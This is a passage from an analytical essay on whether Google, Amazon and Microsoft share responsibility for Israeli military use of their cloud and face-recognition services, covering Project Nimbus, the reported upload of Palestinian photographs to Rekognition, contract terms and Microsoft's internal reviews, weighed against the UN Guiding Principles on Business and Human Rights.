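The military has also planned to put more sensitive systems on Project Sirius, a private cloud for the military and the Defense Ministry that was first reported in 2021. Sirius is meant to be cut off from the internet but built on the large cloud companies' technology. In May 2024 the military advertised for an expert to "prepare the upload of core, operational systems" to it. No technology company had signed a Sirius contract by August 2024. If Google or Amazon won the contract and the military moved its targeting applications to Sirius, they would run on that company's infrastructure. Cancelling Nimbus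 would not necessarily prevent this, because Sirius has its own tender.

### The photographs sent to Amazon

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* describes a November 2026 Guardian report by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, based on leaked documents and military sources. The Guardian reported that a military department called Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. In early 2024 the department told Amazon it wanted to use Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, for a face recognition project. Soldiers had been routinely photographing displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza.

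Rekognition locates a face in a picture, maps its features and compares them with those of another face to produce a similarity score. Amazon warns that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a match. *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* (Truzman, 2026), written for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, criticised the newspaper for leaving this out. For public-safety uses, Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99% and a human check of the results. That check becomes more important as the collection of photographs grows. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, comparing one new face with 3.5 million photographs would produce an average of 3.5 false matches.

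It is unclear what the military did with any matches. Truzman says The Guardian reported that Rekognition was used to identify hostages and, separately, that "facial recognition technology" was used to identify suspected militants, without naming the product. The Jerusalem Post attributes both uses to Rekognition. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest that credits Haaretz, says nobody knows whether the system became operational. Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead* reports that a project started by volunteers also used Rekognition to identify some 60 missing people after the attack of 7 October.

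AWS told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and would not discuss its relationship with them without their consent. It denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying customers regularly visit for briefings and meetings. The reply about visibility does not answer the main allegation, because a customer can tell Amazon what its files are for even if Amazon cannot look inside them. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) points out that, according to the leaked documents, the military did this. The Israeli military declined to discuss what it buys for its operations when The Jerusalem Post asked about the report.

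The photographs are easier to connect to Nimbus than the intelligence store described in 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* cites a Guardian report that Israel had transferred sensitive intelligence and military data to AWS under the Nimbus contract. The Hürriyet article does not say which contract paid for the face analysis. Biometric Update reported that training documents published in 2022 list face detection among the Nimbus tools. Face detection only finds a face in a picture and does not identify the person.

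Nothing in this coverage connects the photographs to Lavender or Gospel. Hürriyet mentions Lavender only as background. A face match at a checkpoint could in principle help the military locate someone on a target list, but nobody has reported that Rekognition's results went into such a list. The upload also came too late to play any part in the mass strikes of the war's first weeks.

### Google Photos and the arms makers

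Google Photos, a consumer app for storing and sorting pictures, is not part of Nimbus. According to The Intercept (2024), the New York Times reported that the Israeli military used the app in Gaza together with face recognition software from Corsight, an Israeli company. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, writes that Unit 8200 ran the programme and used it to find faces in crowds and grainy drone footage.

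The programme sometimes marked civilians as wanted militants. According to Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza*, the poet Mosab Abu Toha said that soldiers pulled him aside at a checkpoint as his family fled, beat and interrogated him over two days, and then told him it had been a "mistake". Google said its Photos app "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That is compatible with the reported use, because the military could supply the names itself and use the app to find the same faces in new pictures. Google could restrict such use through its rules for the app, but ending Nimbus would not stop the military from using a consumer product. Truzman is right that these errors involved Corsight and Google Photos, so they do not show how accurate Rekognition was.

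AWS has also reportedly sold cloud services to Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, two state-owned arms makers. These sales are relevant to whether Amazon should supply the arms industry, but they are not evidence that Lavender or Gospel depends on Amazon. An engineer at either company could use the services to design a missile without handling the military's list of people and buildings to bomb.

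## What the companies knew and what they could refuse

The argument's third premise is that a company that knowingly supports AI targeting shares responsibility for the result and should withdraw. This conflates knowledge, control and responsibility, but a company can have one without another. A supplier may expect a customer to misuse its product but have signed away the power to stop it, or it may be able to cut the customer off immediately but not know what the customer is doing.

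### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The usual standard for such cases is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The code is voluntary, and Google says it follows it, according to The Intercept (2025). The principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm. A company causes harm if its own conduct brings the harm about. It contributes if its conduct helps or encourages someone else to cause harm. It is directly linked if it has done neither, but harm done by a business partner is tied to its products or services.

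Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017) sets out different duties for each relation. A company that causes harm should stop it and provide a remedy, and one that contributes should do the same to the extent of its contribution. A company that is only directly linked to the harm does not have to provide a remedy, but it should use its leverage, meaning its power to change the partner's behaviour. John Ruggie (2016), who wrote the Principles, said that ending the relationship must also be an option, particularly when the abuses are severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time.

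Under these definitions, Google and Amazon do not cause deaths in Gaza by selling cloud services, because the military chooses the targets and carries out the strikes. A company that built Lavender, or hosted it knowing what it was for, would be contributing to those deaths, but nobody has shown that either company did so.

Before some strikes, officers reportedly looked up intelligence stored on Amazon's servers. If those officers are right, Amazon was at least directly linked to any unlawful harm the strikes did. It is harder to judge whether Amazon contributed to that harm, because that depends on how much the data mattered, which the sources dispute, and on what Amazon knew or should have known. The servers are much more closely involved in mass surveillance, because storing the recordings is part of carrying it out.

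General computing power is further removed from the harm. Under the Principles, the harm must be tied to the company's product, and it is not enough that the customer does harm somewhere. A server that runs the army's payroll has no such tie to an air strike, even if it frees a military server for marking targets. If that counted as a tie, any company that sells the army electricity would be tied to every strike too.

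A company that shares responsibility for a harm does not necessarily have to withdraw right away. If it is only directly linked to the harm, it is supposed to put pressure on its customer first. This would help Google and Amazon's case, but they did not keep the means to apply that pressure.

### What Google's statement denies

Google answers questions about Nimbus and the military with nearly the same sentence each time. In April 2024 it told TIME that its work was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. The same line appears in evidence given to a Canadian parliamentary committee, transcribed on openparliament.ca.

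The denial is narrower than it seems. "Directed at" describes what the contract is for, but a customer can use a service for something else. The rest of the sentence excludes only military work that is secret or highly sensitive and also relevant to weapons or intelligence. The denial would not cover an unclassified army database of phone numbers, even if an officer later used it to find someone to bomb.

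Google gave The Verge a slightly different version of the denial that same month, according to a copy of the article on TechYes. That version says "highly sensitive, classified, or military", which seems to cover unclassified military work too, if it is relevant to weapons or intelligence. It is hard to tell which version Google means.

Google also told TIME that its customers were ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education". KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus* reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described Nimbus as a request for proposals from the Finance Ministry. But The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that the Defence Ministry and the military are Nimbus customers.

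TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* gives the clearest example. TIME saw a draft contract dated 27 March 2024 under which Google would charge the Defence Ministry more than $1 million for a year of consulting. The ministry already had a "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google's cloud through which it could store data and use AI services. It wanted to open the landing zone to "multiple units", and Google would help with the design. The price included a 15% discount under the "Nimbus framework".

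The copy TIME saw was unsigned, though a Google employee had commented that the parties would sign offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". The draft did not say what the units would run, so it does not refute Google's statement. But it shows that nearly six months into the war, Google was negotiating more work with the defence ministry, which is missing from the list of finance, healthcare, transport and education.

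Documents that The Washington Post described in January 2025 show that Google was in contact with the IDF itself. In a document from November 2023, a Google employee thanked a colleague for handling an IDF request. Months later, employees asked for more access to AI tools on the IDF's behalf. No Tech for Apartheid says the tools included Vertex, Google's platform for building AI applications, and its Gemini models, and that Google was partly trying to win the business before Amazon did.

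Google cannot plausibly say that it sold a general service to a government and did not know that the military was using it. But the campaign overstated the case when it wrote that this reporting "officially debunks" Google's statement, because no outsider has said what the military did with the tools.

### What Google expected before it signed

Google had also considered the risks about three months before it won the tender. An internal report from January 2021, obtained by The Intercept, estimated that an Israeli cloud region could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. It also warned that Israel could use Google's services for "the facilitation of human rights violations", including in the West Bank, and that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what its customer was doing.

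Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI from the Israeli military. It also recommended writing Google's AI principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance, according to Deccan Herald's *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Google does not seem to have withheld AI from the military, since The Intercept had reported by 2022 that the Defence Ministry could use the full range of Google Cloud's AI tools. In February 2025 Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

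According to the leaked material, Nimbus was to carry unclassified work for the Defence Ministry and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, while classified work would go through a separate contract code-named Natrolite. If Natrolite went ahead, Google's public statement about Nimbus could be true even while the company did classified work for Israel under that contract. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about it.

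Google would also have a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company and take part in drills with the security agencies. This complicates any claim about what "Google" knew, because some of its staff may know things that their own managers are not allowed to hear.

The 2021 report shows that Google foresaw a general risk, with the West Bank as its example. It does not show that Google expected AI to draw up target lists in Gaza, and it predates the first Gospel investigation by almost three years. But Google could learn more as the war went on. In September 2024, EFF (2024) pointed Google to the +972 and Local Call report on military use of the cloud and asked what it had done in response. In 2025, the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, recommended that shareholders vote against an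 independent audit of how the company checks whether customers' use of its products contributes to human rights harms.

Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights told The Intercept that a company has to react if the risk of misuse grows, and that ignoring that risk makes liability more likely. No court has really tested this for software. The lawyers The Intercept consulted expected a court to ask whether Google "knew or should have known" that its services were enabling atrocities.

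These assessments are Google's and are not evidence of what Amazon expected in 2021. The best evidence of what Amazon knew is more recent and concerns face recognition. The military reportedly told Amazon what it wanted to do with its photographs of Palestinians.

### What the contract lets them refuse

The Intercept (2024) quotes Google as saying that Israeli ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Such terms normally let a cloud company suspend a customer who harms people. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, which suggest that the terms do not give Google that power under Nimbus.

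The +972 article that The Wire republished as *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink* reports that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that cut off a service anyway would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service it likes as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The government noted in a memo some months after the signing that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract.

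Google's statement could still be literally true. The ministries may well have agreed to Google's terms, but the contract prevails wherever it conflicts with them. A second internal Google report, also seen by The Intercept, warned that such conflicts would be resolved in the customer's favour.

The leaked documents also describe a secret signal for cases where a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel. The company would have to pay Israel within 24 hours of handing over the data, and the amount would be based on the dialling code of the court's country. It would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the order barred the company from revealing even the country, the payment would be 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that their demands about American orders "might collide" with US law.

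The payment would signal to Israel that a foreign investigation was under way. This matters, even though the signal has nothing to do with choosing targets, because such an investigation is one of the few ways evidence of misuse could come out.

Both companies deny acting unlawfully. Amazon said it had no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google called the idea that it would evade its legal duties "categorically wrong". Neither company said whether it had ever sent the signal, and Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless". It confirmed that both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations", but would not disclose them.

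If the report is right, the companies cannot apply the pressure that the Guiding Principles expect of them, because a cloud company's leverage is mostly the threat to suspend service. This is a poor excuse, since they accepted the terms in 2021, when they could have refused, and Google already had a document describing the problem. They reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept those terms.

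The companies could still break the contract and accept the consequences, or refuse work that goes beyond it. The reported terms stop Google from withdrawing services, but nothing in them obviously required it to offer the Defence Ministry a year of consulting in the middle of a war. Waiting for the contract to run out is less promising. The first term is seven years, but Israel can extend the deal to as many as 23, with "limited ability for Google to walk away", according to the second internal report.

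### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft sells cloud services to the Israeli Defence Ministry outside Nimbus, under its standard terms. In May 2025 the company said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or Azure cloud to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

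In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the system recorded millions of calls a day, and leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, though perhaps not all of it was Unit 8200's. Intelligence sources said they had used the calls to prepare air strikes.

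Microsoft opened a second review, which, unlike the first, found evidence supporting parts of the report. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff this on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* and said the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry.

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal messages, without opening the military's files. Those records were enough to reveal the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Amazon could do a similar review even if it cannot see customers' workloads, as it usually says. Both Google and Amazon have their own invoices and emails, and nothing in the reported Nimbus terms stops them from reading these records.

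The first review shows the risk of trusting a supplier that investigates itself and finds nothing wrong. Microsoft published that finding while the calls were reportedly on its servers, and Smith acknowledged that the journalists had sources with information the company could not access. The Israeli office may have been part of the problem. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left after headquarters investigated whether local managers had been open about how the Defence Ministry used Microsoft's systems.

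Microsoft acted narrowly, enforcing a rule against mass surveillance while much of its other work for the ministry continued. It has not said that Azure played any part in a strike. In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts.

What Unit 8200 kept on Azure does not show what the military keeps with Google or Amazon under Nimbus, nor does Microsoft's freedom to suspend a customer show that those two companies have the same freedom. In May 2026, EFF asked them, "If Microsoft can do it, why can't you?" They reportedly signed a contract that forbids them from cutting off services, but the question is a good one when applied to investigating and publishing the results.

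### Whether another supplier would step in

If Google and Amazon withdrew, the military could buy from someone else, in which case the companies would lose money without making anyone in Gaza safer.

Events after Microsoft's decision support this objection. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the phone calls to AWS. An Israeli official told CNN that the decision had not impaired the military's capabilities, according to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. The official had a motive to say so, but stored data is easy to move. Transferring 11,500 terabytes would take about 11 days over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. By May 2026, Globes reported estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

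But the replacements were the two Nimbus companies, so the episode shows only that Israel can do without one large supplier while two others are contractually bound to serve it. If it lost those two as well, it would probably find another supplier, since Oracle and IBM also bid for Nimbus. It might wait longer or pay more, and the AI services, which Colonel Dembinsky valued more than the storage, might be weaker.

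Israel's negotiators seem to have thought that losing a supplier would hurt. They worried that the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders, and they wrote penalties into the contract to prevent it. This suggests that changing suppliers is expensive enough to be worth negotiating hard to avoid, but it does not show that Google and Amazon are irreplaceable, because any large customer wants continuity.

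The campaign's better reply is that the objection concerns what a withdrawal would achieve, not who is responsible. A company that contributes to harm is responsible for its contribution even if a competitor would have done the same, and the Guiding Principles make no exception for goods the customer could buy elsewhere. Otherwise, every supplier in a competitive market could use its competitors as an excuse. But this reply supports a duty to stop only if a company is contributing to harm, which is still unproven for Google and Amazon. It also gives the campaign no grounds for promising that ending Nimbus would reduce the bombing.
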